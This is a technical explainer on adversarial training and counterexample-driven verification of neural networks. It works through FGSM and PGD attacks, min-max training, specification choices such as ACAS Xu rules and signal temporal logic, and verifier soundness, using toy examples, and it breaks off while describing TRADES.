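# Adversarial training and counterexample-driven verification as ways to find corner cases

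## Corner cases, adversarial examples and counterexamples

A machine learning system can do well on average and still fail badly on particular inputs. Engineers call these inputs corner cases, and two families of methods are used to find them and then fix the system. In adversarial training, while a model learns, an opponent searches for inputs that make it fail. Counterexample-driven verification comes from hardware and software checking. An engineer writes down a property the system must have, and a program looks for an input that breaks the property or proves that there is none. The two families developed in separate research communities, which use different words for much the same things.

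### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers. It takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. It computes this output in layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and then applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A classifier's answer is the label with the highest score.

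Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over many examples. The loss J measures how badly the network does on an input x whose correct answer is y. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step uses the gradient to move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Someone who wants the network to fail can hold the weights fixed and use the gradient to change the pixels instead. The gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ, gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each pixel got brighter, and it takes little computation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, so that the image x became x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ). This changed the label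 that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph, even though ε was no bigger than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

### Two senses of "corner case"

Some corner cases are situations that rarely occur in use. For example, a car's camera system trained on millions of ordinary road scenes might encounter, at dusk, a lorry lying on its side across both lanes. The scene is hard because the training data contained little or nothing like it, not because someone designed it to defeat the system. The engineer wants to know how often such scenes occur and how serious the consequences are.

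Other corner cases are the worst inputs in an allowed set. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a classifier to tell whether an image shows a car, using the internal features of a network with about a billion parameters. They took pictures that the classifier recognised as cars and altered them so slightly that they had to magnify the difference to display it. The classifier no longer recognised the cars. A camera on a real road is very unlikely to produce that exact pattern of pixel changes. The altered picture is a corner case because somebody searched images close to the original for one that the classifier would get wrong.

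A test fleet that drives far enough will encounter a few rare scenes, but random trials can miss the worst case altogether. Szegedy and colleagues measured this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in one small network. Changes found by search, averaging 0.058 on a comparable scale, made the same network misclassify every training image.

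An input that will never turn up by chance can still matter, because an attacker might supply it or because it reveals something about the model. Goodfellow and colleagues grant that such inputs are "unlikely to occur naturally" but take them as evidence that a model can score well on tests even when it has learned poorly what makes a picture a picture of a car. This evidence is a reason to investigate the model, but it does not measure how often the model will fail on the road.

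Searching for worst cases first requires a specification, which is a set of allowed inputs together with the outputs that are acceptable for them. A counterexample is an allowed input for which the system's output is not acceptable. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) uses essentially these definitions. They do not restrict a specification to tiny pixel changes. The allowed set can also be the overturned lorries, if an engineer can describe them precisely enough, though choosing a specification is a separate problem.

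An adversarial example is a counterexample to the specification that small changes to an input must not change the model's answer. For images, the allowed set is often every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, and an output is acceptable if the original label still ranks highest. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes a range of published attacks in this form and identifies two ways to set up the search. One is to search for the smallest change that alters the answer, as Szegedy and colleagues did. The other is to fix the size of the change and search for the greatest loss, as Goodfellow and colleagues did.

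### Bounding the smallest margin from both sides

A specification only sorts outputs into acceptable and unacceptable, but a search also needs a measure of how close an output is to violating it. Searches therefore use a margin, a number computed from the output that is negative exactly when the specification is violated. For a classifier, the margin can be the score of the correct label minus the highest of the other scores. Boetius and colleagues call the function that computes the margin a satisfaction function, and use it to turn verification into a minimisation problem. If m* is the smallest margin over all allowed inputs, the network satisfies the specification if and only if m* is not negative. When searching for failures of a fixed network, both families therefore try to determine whether any allowed input has a negative margin.

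For a linear classifier one can answer with pencil and paper. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let the score be w·x + b, and let the margin be y(w·x + b). If every pixel may move by at most ε, pixel i can lower the margin by at most ε|wᵢ|, and all the pixels can do their worst at once. So

m* = y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The signed step of Goodfellow and colleagues reaches this minimum exactly. Their explanation of why adversarial examples exist also follows from the formula. If the weights have average size a, the n pixels together can lower the margin by εan, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images altered with ε = 0.25, although people can still read the altered digits.

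The formula no longer works when the network has hidden layers. The margin then has many local minima, and in general there is no simple formula for the lowest value, m*. One can still find lower and upper bounds on m*.

The upper bound on m* comes from trying inputs. If some allowed input has a margin of 0.3, then m* is at most 0.3. An attack searches for inputs with low margins, and the lowest margin it finds is the upper bound. The lower bound comes from a verifier, which can replace the network with a simpler approximation that errs only on the pessimistic side. Dreossi and colleagues describe one method, by Dvijotham and others, that relaxes the minimisation problem until it yields such a bound. They call the result an upper bound on the worst violation, which is the same bound with the sign reversed.

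If the attack finds a negative margin, it has found a counterexample. If the verifier's lower bound is zero or positive, no counterexample exists. If the two bounds are equal, they give m* exactly. If the smallest margin the attack finds is positive but the verifier's lower bound is negative, the question of whether a counterexample exists remains open.

A toy case shows how that can happen to a network with nothing wrong with it. Let the input be a single number x between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

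1.5 + ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x).

An attack that moves downhill from any starting point other than the peak at x = 0 ends at −1 or 1, where the margin is 1.5. A crude verifier bounds the two ReLU terms separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the margin cannot be less than 1.5 + 0 − 2 = −0.5. The minimum margin is therefore between −0.5 and 1.5, which leaves open whether the margin can be negative. No real input has a margin of −0.5, because the first term would need x = −1 and the second x = 1.

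If we cut the range at 0 and repeat the sum on each half, the bound is 1.5 on the left and 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5 on the right. Both bounds are positive, so the specification holds, and the verifier did not need to find the true minimum to prove it.

### What an empty search means

A falsifier, such as a gradient attack, is a search that can find counterexamples but cannot prove that there are none. Anyone can check a counterexample it finds by running the network on that input. If the attack finds nothing, there may be no counterexample, or the attack may have stopped at a local optimum and missed one elsewhere.

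A verifier tries to prove that the specification holds for every allowed input and may return a counterexample instead. It is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. The crude verifier above is sound but not complete, because it could return neither on the uncut range.

Some papers use "sound" and "complete" differently. Boetius and colleagues call a counterexample search sound if it computes valid upper bounds on m*, and complete if it is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever one exists. By their definition a gradient attack is sound, because the margin at any allowed input is an upper bound on m*. This is a sensible requirement for a search, but a reader who assumes the usual meaning of "sound" will wrongly conclude that an attack that finds no counterexample has proved there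 are none. Under their definitions, finding none is a proof only if the search is complete, because a complete search would have found a counterexample if one existed.

### Where the two families came from

Counterexample-guided methods are the older family. A model checker tests a hardware or software design against a specification by examining the states the design can reach, and the number of states explodes as designs grow. In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues proposed checking a smaller, abstract model that lumps states together, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. The abstract model has every behaviour of the real design and some extra ones, so for the kind of specification they considered, a proof carries over to the real design, but a counterexample may not. Their illustration is a traffic light that cycles from red to green to yellow. If green and yellow are lumped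 together as "go", the abstract light can stay on "go" for ever, which breaks the rule that red must always come round again. The real light obeys the rule, so the counterexample is spurious.

Their method uses the spurious counterexample to decide which lumped state to split, and then checks again. (Cutting the toy range at 0 was a similar split.) Clarke and colleagues credit Kurshan with starting this line of work. They added a finer and fully automatic way of splitting, and tried it on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches that two existing model checkers could not verify. After three refinements, the method found a subtle error.

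Six years later, Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues used counterexamples to write programs in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*. The programmer leaves holes in the code, and a solver fills them so that the program works on every counterexample collected so far. One task was to count the 1s in a 16-bit word, and the solver took 21 rounds to find a program that was correct on all 65,536 such words. In *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík later named a more general version of the method counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. The original loop was guaranteed to end because a finite program has finitely many inputs. Boetius and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not carry over to neural networks, which usually have infinitely many allowed inputs.

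The term "adversarial example" dates from the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. They searched with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and found an adversarial example for every image they tried on every network they studied. Many of these also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on different images, so the cause could not be a quirk of one training run. They also kept a pool of adversarial examples, refreshed it continually and mixed it into the training data, much as the synthesis researchers had kept their counterexamples. One small network trained this way reached a test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% with weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) alone. These errors were measured on ordinary test images, so they do not show how well the retrained network would have resisted a new attack.

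Each search took a lot of computation, which limited progress on the idea until Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with their single signed step. Before adversarial training, one of their digit classifiers got 89.4% of attacked images wrong. A larger version, trained on an equal mix of the losses on clean and attacked images, got 17.9% wrong. As a control, they trained with two kinds of random noise of the same maximum size, and the error rates stayed at 86.2% and 90.4%, so the improvement came from the search. But the 17.9% comes from one attack, and an attack is a falsifier, so the figure is only a lower bound on the share of images that some allowed change would make the classifier get wrong.

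In the same year, *Generative Adversarial Nets*, by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, and people soon began to confuse the two ideas. The word "adversarial" still has several meanings. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes the usual form of adversarial training, in which an opponent changes each training input within an allowed set to raise the loss, while the network adjusts its weights to lower it. In virtual adversarial training, the opponent changes the input to shift the network's own prediction, which requires no correct label. In domain-adversarial training, a second network predicts which source an input came from, and the first learns features that reveal as little as possible about the source. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting, the opponent may be another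 agent trained to make the first one fail. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce samples that a second network cannot distinguish from real data. A perfect GAN generator produces realistic pictures, but a picture is a counterexample only if a given system violates a given specification on it.

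## Defining the failure to look for

Choosing the specification is one of the hardest problems in verification and the least discussed, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). For example, an engineer testing a camera system that detects obstacles for a car could search over tiny changes to the pixels of stored photographs, ranges of measured speeds and distances, every scene that a graphics program can draw, or entire drives. This choice determines where the correct answers come from and which corner cases the search cannot reach.

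### Small changes to a labelled photograph

Let x be a photograph whose correct label is c, and let s(x, j) be the network's score for label j. The specification that adversarial examples violate, which is the most common one in research, is then

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then s(x′, c) ≥ s(x′, j) for every label j.

The images x′ that meet the condition form a ball around x. Whoever labelled x supplied the correct label, and the specification applies it to every other image in the ball, although nobody looks at those images.

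This specification requires almost no knowledge of the application. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) contrasts robustness to small changes, which is desirable for every network, with properties that engineers must develop by hand for each system. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) argues that research still centres on robustness partly because it is often impractical or impossible to specify what a learned system should actually do.

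The ball leaves out most of what an engineer would call a corner case. It usually does not contain the same photograph turned by a few degrees, and the overturned lorry lies outside every ball unless the collection already includes a picture of one. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a specification should ideally cover the inputs the network will meet in use. That set usually has no precise mathematical definition, so people use small regions around the training examples instead.

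One could drop the labelled photograph and require that any two inputs close to each other get similar outputs. But an arbitrary input has no known label, so, as *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) points out, a single run of the network can no longer reveal a violation. The rule is also too strict when the outputs are labels, because any useful classifier gives different labels to close inputs on either side of a boundary. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a variant that allows such differences near the boundary.

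The engineer still has to choose ε. Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest image that people would label differently. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes the problems with making ε smaller or larger than ε*. If ε is smaller, the network may still fail on images just outside the ball that people would give the same label as x. If ε is larger, the ball contains images whose correct label differs from that of x, and a network that satisfies the specification gets them wrong. The distance ε* varies from image to image, but experiments normally use one ε for a whole collection.

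### When attacked images stop fitting their labels

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked how often this happens. They attacked their best classifier on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The classifier still classified 73.71% of the images correctly, a share called its robust accuracy. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images it got wrong.

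Assuming the raters would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set was 90.46%, which works out at about 64% on the images they saw. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of its four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, 7.3% of the full set. In 39% of these, the classifier and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class.

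The figure of a tenth is a rough estimate, because all three raters belonged to the research team and nobody checked the assumption about the 7,371 images. The raters also made mistakes on the unaltered versions, so the attack does not account for the whole shortfall. Still, the 727 images are enough to distort the benchmark. When Bartoldson and colleagues left them out, the classifier's score rose to 79.49% and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. Robust accuracy is too high if the attack misses real counterexamples, and too low if it produces images that no longer match their labels.

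Training on such images could make a model worse. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), researchers altered handwritten digits so that people would read them as different digits, and kept the alterations that worked. For alterations limited by the number of pixels changed, a classifier that resisted ordinary attacks matched people's new reading on only 38% of the digits, compared with 54% for a baseline classifier.

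The problem probably grows as defences improve. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) analyses a simplified classification task in which one feature is strongly related to the correct label and many others are only weakly related to it. An attack on an ordinary classifier can exploit the weak features without changing the correct label. A robust classifier relies on the strong feature, so an attack has to change that feature, which may also change the correct label.

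### Ranges of physical inputs

When each input is a physical measurement, an engineer can give it a lower and an upper limit and state a rule for the output. The allowed set is then a box:

if lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every input i, then the output obeys the rule.

An example comes from ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes a distance, two angles and two speeds and returns five scores, and the lowest score is the advice. Let y₁ be the score for "clear of conflict", which means that the aircraft can hold its course. One rule, in the units of the networks' inputs, is

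if distance ≥ 55,947.691, own speed ≥ 1,145 and intruder's speed ≤ 60, then max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅) − y₁ ≥ 0.

In other words, when the other aircraft is far away and slow, "clear of conflict" must not be the least recommended option. The left-hand side of the final inequality is the margin.

These rules don't require anyone to label examples. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote nine of them. A box, which sets limits on each input, can cover a huge range of encounters that nobody has recorded, including rare ones. A counterexample is an encounter that a pilot could understand.

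But the rules constrain the network only inside their boxes, and often only loosely. A network that advises a hard left turn away from a distant, slow aircraft satisfies the rule above as long as "clear of conflict" does not come last. Boxes also work badly for photographs, because no set of ranges for individual pixels picks out the images that show a pedestrian. A box can also contain inputs that do not correspond to any real situation. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input coded as 0 or 1. Verifiers handle the range from 0 to 1 more easily than two separate values, but that range allows meaningless counterexamples, such as one at 0.97.

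A small error in a rule can also make it trivially true. In the appendix version of this rule, the maximum runs over all five scores, including y₁. Since y₁ − y₁ = 0, the margin can never be negative, and a verifier could prove the rule for any network. Boetius and colleagues evidently used the intended version in their experiments, because they found 34 networks that violated it.

### Scenes fed to a renderer

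A renderer is a program that draws an image from a description of a scene. The description θ might list the position and colour of each car, the camera angle and the lighting. Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, put the specification on these parameters instead of the pixels. If R is the renderer and F is the network, it becomes

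if θ′ is close to θ, then F(R(θ′)) ≈ F(R(θ)).

A small turn of the camera may alter almost every pixel but still count as a small change to the scene. In one example, changing the positions, orientations and colours of cars made a detector miss a grey car in the immediate foreground. Counterexamples made by changing the scene are also more likely to occur on a real road than those made by altering individual pixels.

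The formula compares the network's outputs before and after the change, so a detector that misses the car both times passes. An engineer can avoid this by taking the correct answer from the scene description, which records where each car is. This works only if the car stays visible. If the search moves the car behind a building, the description will still list it even though the camera can't see it. Attacked photographs can have the same problem when they keep a label that no longer fits.

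Closeness is also harder to define for scenes than for pixels. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a single measure of distance can cover such different parameters, or what it would mean to add a small amount to the weather. The search can only find scenes that the renderer has parameters for, so it cannot find an overturned lorry if every lorry in the program is upright. The specification also does not cover differences between the renderer's images and those of a real camera.

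### Rules over a whole drive

A camera system can make a mistake that has no effect on where the car goes. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that it is very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception, whereas engineers can describe precisely what the whole car must do. Their example is an automatic braking system, with the rule

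at all times, if the car is moving, then its distance to any obstacle is greater than Δ.

The engineers who design the car supply the rule, and nobody has to label individual images. The rule is written in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. The allowed inputs are the starting conditions and surroundings of a drive, and the output is the whole trajectory.

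Signal temporal logic also gives each trajectory a robustness value, which can serve as the margin. (This differs from robustness to small pixel changes.) "Always" becomes a minimum over time and "eventually" a maximum, as *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) sets out. If two conditions have values ρ₁ and ρ₂, "the first implies the second" has the value max(−ρ₁, ρ₂). This definition is standard, and *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) also uses it.

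Suppose that Δ is 2 metres and that "moving" means a speed v above 0.1 metres per second. If d is the distance to the obstacle, the value for a drive is

ρ = minimum over time of max(0.1 − v, d − 2).

| Time (s) | v | d | 0.1 − v | d − 2 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | −9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 | −4.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 |

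The smallest value in the last column is −0.5, so the car broke the rule. At two seconds it was still moving and was half a metre too close. At three seconds it was even closer, but the rule no longer applied because the car had stopped.

According to a theorem in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019), a trajectory satisfies the rule whenever the value is positive and violates it whenever the value is negative. Conventions differ at exactly zero. The size of the value is less reliable. If the car had been rolling at 0.2 metres per second in the third row, the value would have been −0.1, which is a speed rather than a distance. In kilometres per hour, the value for the same drive would be −0.36.

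With this specification, the engineer looks only for mistakes that affect the car's safety. But the result also depends on the simulated surroundings and the rest of the car. A detector may miss a cyclist without the car breaking the rule, because the simulated cyclist happened to turn away. Seshia and colleagues also note that a rule for the whole car does not yield a specification for the network inside it, though engineers can use the rule to decide where to search for counterexamples. A car that never moves also satisfies the braking rule, so the engineer has to add another rule, such as requiring the car to eventually reach its destination.

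### What a proof covers

A verifier will prove that a network meets a bad specification as readily as a good one, and even a good specification may not be about the system people will use. Cordeiro and colleagues split the argument for a whole program into three proofs. The first shows that the network has some property. The second shows that this property carries over when the program converts real-world data into the network's input and converts the output back. The third shows that the rest of the program then behaves as required. Neural network verifiers normally supply only the first.

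Even that proof may apply only to an idealised network, because many verifiers assume exact real numbers, while computers round the result of almost every operation. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard, who found inputs on which rounding breaks a property that a verifier had proved. Conversely, a verifier may return a counterexample that does not break the property in the actual program.

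### A network with one narrow failure

A network with a single input is small enough to check by hand, and the methods in later sections can all be tried on it. Its input x can be any number from −1 to 1, its margin is

f(x) = 0.2 + 0.4·ReLU(x + 1) − 3.4·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 7·ReLU(x − 0.8),

and the specification is that f(x) stays above 0. Since ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the term with x − 0.5 has no effect until x passes 0.5, and the term with x − 0.8 has none until x passes 0.8. The graph of f therefore consists of three straight pieces. It rises with slope 0.4, falls with slope 0.4 − 3.4 = −3 after 0.5, and rises again with slope −3 + 7 = 4 after 0.8.

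| x | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The network violates the specification at x = 0.8, where the margin is smallest. As x increases, f falls to zero at 0.5 + 0.8/3 ≈ 0.767 and rises back to zero at 0.8 + 0.1/4 = 0.825. The counterexamples lie between these two points, in a stretch about 0.058 wide, which is only about 2.9% of the whole interval's width of 2.

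An engineer who tests 20 values, each drawn at random from the interval, misses the failure with probability 0.971²⁰, or about 55%. A 95% chance of finding it requires 102 random values. The odds get much worse with more input variables. If a failure occurred only when three variables each fell in a stretch this narrow, it would occupy about one part in 40,000 of the allowed set, and 20 random tests would almost certainly miss it.

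## Adversarial training with gradient attacks

A random test that passes gives the engineer almost no help in choosing the next one. A gradient shows which small changes to an input would lower the margin, so an attack can use it to move towards a failure instead of relying on chance. Most adversarial training relies on an attack of this kind, so the training leaves out any failures the attack doesn't find.

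### The one-step attack and PGD

Researchers now call the signed step of Goodfellow and colleagues the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It moves every pixel by the full ε using a single gradient computed at the original image, so it treats the loss as linear across the whole allowed set. This works for a linear classifier, but in a network with hidden layers the gradient can change as the image moves away from the original.

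Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and computes a new gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual attack for training. It runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the allowed set around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
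4. If a pixel has left the allowed set, move it back to the nearest allowed value. (This is the projection.)
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, L for the loss and Π for the projection,

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, ε is 8 and α is 2. The random start puts the pixel at 103, and its gradient is positive for the next three steps. The attack moves it to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The pixel stays at 108 unless its gradient changes sign.

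### Both attacks on the example network

The one-input network from the previous section fails only when x is between about 0.767 and 0.825, and its margin is lowest at x = 0.8, where it is −0.1. An attack can use the margin directly and move x in whichever direction lowers it.

Both attacks start at x = 0 with ε = 1, so the allowed set is the interval from −1 to 1. The slope at x = 0 is 0.4, so the margin falls as x decreases. FGSM moves directly to −1, where the margin is 0.2. PGD moves left in steps of 0.05, and the slope stays the same all the way. It reaches −1 after 20 steps and stays there because the projection keeps it inside the interval. Both attacks find a lowest margin of 0.2 and no failure.

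Random starting points help PGD find the failure. From any point left of 0.5, PGD moves to −1, and from any point right of 0.5, it moves towards 0.8. The right-hand part is a quarter of the interval, so one random start in four leads to the failure. The chance that ten restarts all miss it is 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%.

That figure assumes small steps. The failing stretch is 0.058 wide, so a longer step can jump over it. From 0.75, where the slope is −3, a step of 0.1 leads to 0.85, where the slope is 4, so the next step leads back to 0.75. The attack alternates between these two points, with margins of 0.05 and 0.1, and never finds the failure. With steps of 0.01, it would have reached 0.77 on its second step and found a margin of −0.01. If every step is 0.1 long, only about 58% of the starts to the right of 0.5 ever land in the failing stretch, and ten restarts miss it about 21% of the time.

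On this network, the gradient isn't worth the computation it takes. Ten restarts of 20 steps each evaluate the network 200 times, and 200 random tests would miss the failure only about 0.3% of the time. The gradient is more useful when there are more inputs. If a failure required three variables to have the right values at once, and gradient descent could reach it from a quarter of each variable's range, one random start in 64 would find it, compared with about one random test in 40,000.

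PGD may miss some failures in real networks, even with many random starts. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. The attacks ended at points far apart, but the losses there were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that uses only gradients, but granted that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. If all 100,000 starts miss such a point, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starts lead to it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to vary, which leaves room for a great many points that random starts would reach even less often.

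Stronger attacks found more failures in their adversarially trained models. Their digit classifier classified 93.2% of test images correctly under 40 steps of PGD from one start, but 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 50.0% under 7 steps to 45.8% under 20. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without a description of the attack used to measure it.

### The min-max objective and the training loop

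Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the images as they are. Mądry and colleagues replace each image's loss with the worst loss in its allowed set S:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. Problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work on statistics in the 1930s and 1940s. If the value of the whole expression is close to zero, no allowed change can fool the network on the images the expression covers.

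Nobody can compute that value for a network of useful size, however. Training uses the loss at the point where the attack stopped, which may be below the true maximum, so a low loss during adversarial training comes with no guarantee. (Certified training minimises an upper bound from a verifier instead.) The training loop is short:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run the attack on each image.
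3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and take one training step.
5. Discard the attacked images and draw the next batch.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps and used seven PGD steps of size 2. They did not restart the attack within a batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. The attack uses most of the compute, since every PGD step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a round of training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary round.

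Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network in three ways, and got these scores on the CIFAR-10 test images:

| Training | Clean images | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| With FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| With PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the share of images classified correctly under the strongest of these attacks from almost zero to nearly half, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about eight percentage points. The method works only if the network has enough capacity. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, even though the same networks classified accurately after ordinary training. An engineer who sees a run collapse this way should try a larger network before concluding that the attack is the problem.

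They also examined what their digit classifier had learned. Its first layer had 32 filters, but the network used only three, each with a single non-zero weight. In effect, the layer set every pixel below a threshold to zero, so small changes to dark pixels did not affect later layers. Thresholding suits digits, which are nearly black and white. It also suits the size of the changes allowed in training, which was at most 0.3 per pixel, and accuracy dropped sharply soon after attacks could exceed that limit. When the researchers built the same features into a network by hand and skipped adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

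### Why the update uses the gradient at the attack's find

The worst-case loss φ(θ) depends on the weights both directly and through the attack, because changing the weights changes the worst inputs. Step 4 of the loop relies on the unstated assumption that the dependence through the attack can be ignored, and treats the attacked image as a fixed training example.

Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, says when this is right. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and exactly one allowed change δ* gives the highest loss, then

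∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

For a very small change in the weights, the worst-case loss changes just as the loss at the worst-case input does. A small enough training step that lowers the loss at that input therefore also lowers the worst-case loss.

Trouble starts when several inputs tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues claimed that the gradient at any one of them would still do. Their proof shows that a step along that gradient raises the worst-case loss, and then treats this as showing that the opposite step lowers it. With ties, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, both now at 0, and two allowed inputs have the losses

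1 + a + 2b and 1 + a − 2b.

Both losses are 1. The attack returns the first input, whose gradient is (1, 2), and a training step of 0.1 on that input sets a to −0.1 and b to −0.2. The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.3, so the worst-case loss increases. A step of 0.01 also increases it, to 1.03. Lowering a and leaving b alone would have reduced both losses.

In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues identified the mistake and gave a counterexample that holds for every learning rate, the number that sets the size of a training step. Near-ties are probably not rare in practice, though exact ties may be. Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with almost the same loss around each image, and a training step of ordinary size that lowers the loss at one could easily raise it at another.

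Latorre and colleagues also proposed a way to choose a direction that does reduce the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, their method made networks robust faster in the early stages of training. But plain PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales the numbers passing through it. The researchers report that current theory cannot explain why.

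The theorem also assumes that the attack has found the true maximum, but PGD often stops at a local one. Mądry and colleagues reply that the theorem still applies to the part of the allowed set where that point is the worst, so the training step makes progress there. This is a much weaker guarantee. On the example network, an attack starting from x = 0 would return −1, and the training step would try to raise the margin at an input that already passes.

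ReLUs cause a further difficulty because they put bends in the loss, where it has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues don't treat this as a problem, because training will practically never hit a bend exactly. The example network gives a slight reason for doubt, since its lowest margin is exactly at a bend, as is usually the case for piecewise linear functions.

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which attacker and classifier take turns, each making the best possible response to the other's last move. They proved that the game may cycle forever, even when the classifier is linear. A stable and robust solution exists in their setting, but taking turns may not reach it. Practical training takes small steps rather than complete best responses, so the result is a warning about the procedure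 and doesn't prove that real training runs will cycle. The best evidence for the standard update is empirical. In training runs by Mądry and colleagues, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

### What each variant optimises

Later methods keep the loop and change what the attack looks for, what the training step minimises, or both.

| Method | The attack maximises | The training step minimises |
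|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Loss on the correct label | Loss on the attacked image |
| One-step training | A straight-line estimate of that loss | Loss on the attacked image |
| TRADES | Change in the network's prediction | Loss on the clean image plus β times the change |
| Virtual adversarial training | Change in the network's prediction | The change, plus ordinary loss where labels exist |
| Non-zero-sum training | Best wrong score minus the correct score | Loss on the attacked image |

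TRADES, which Zhang and others proposed in 2019, separates accuracy from stability. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, give its objective as

loss(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)).

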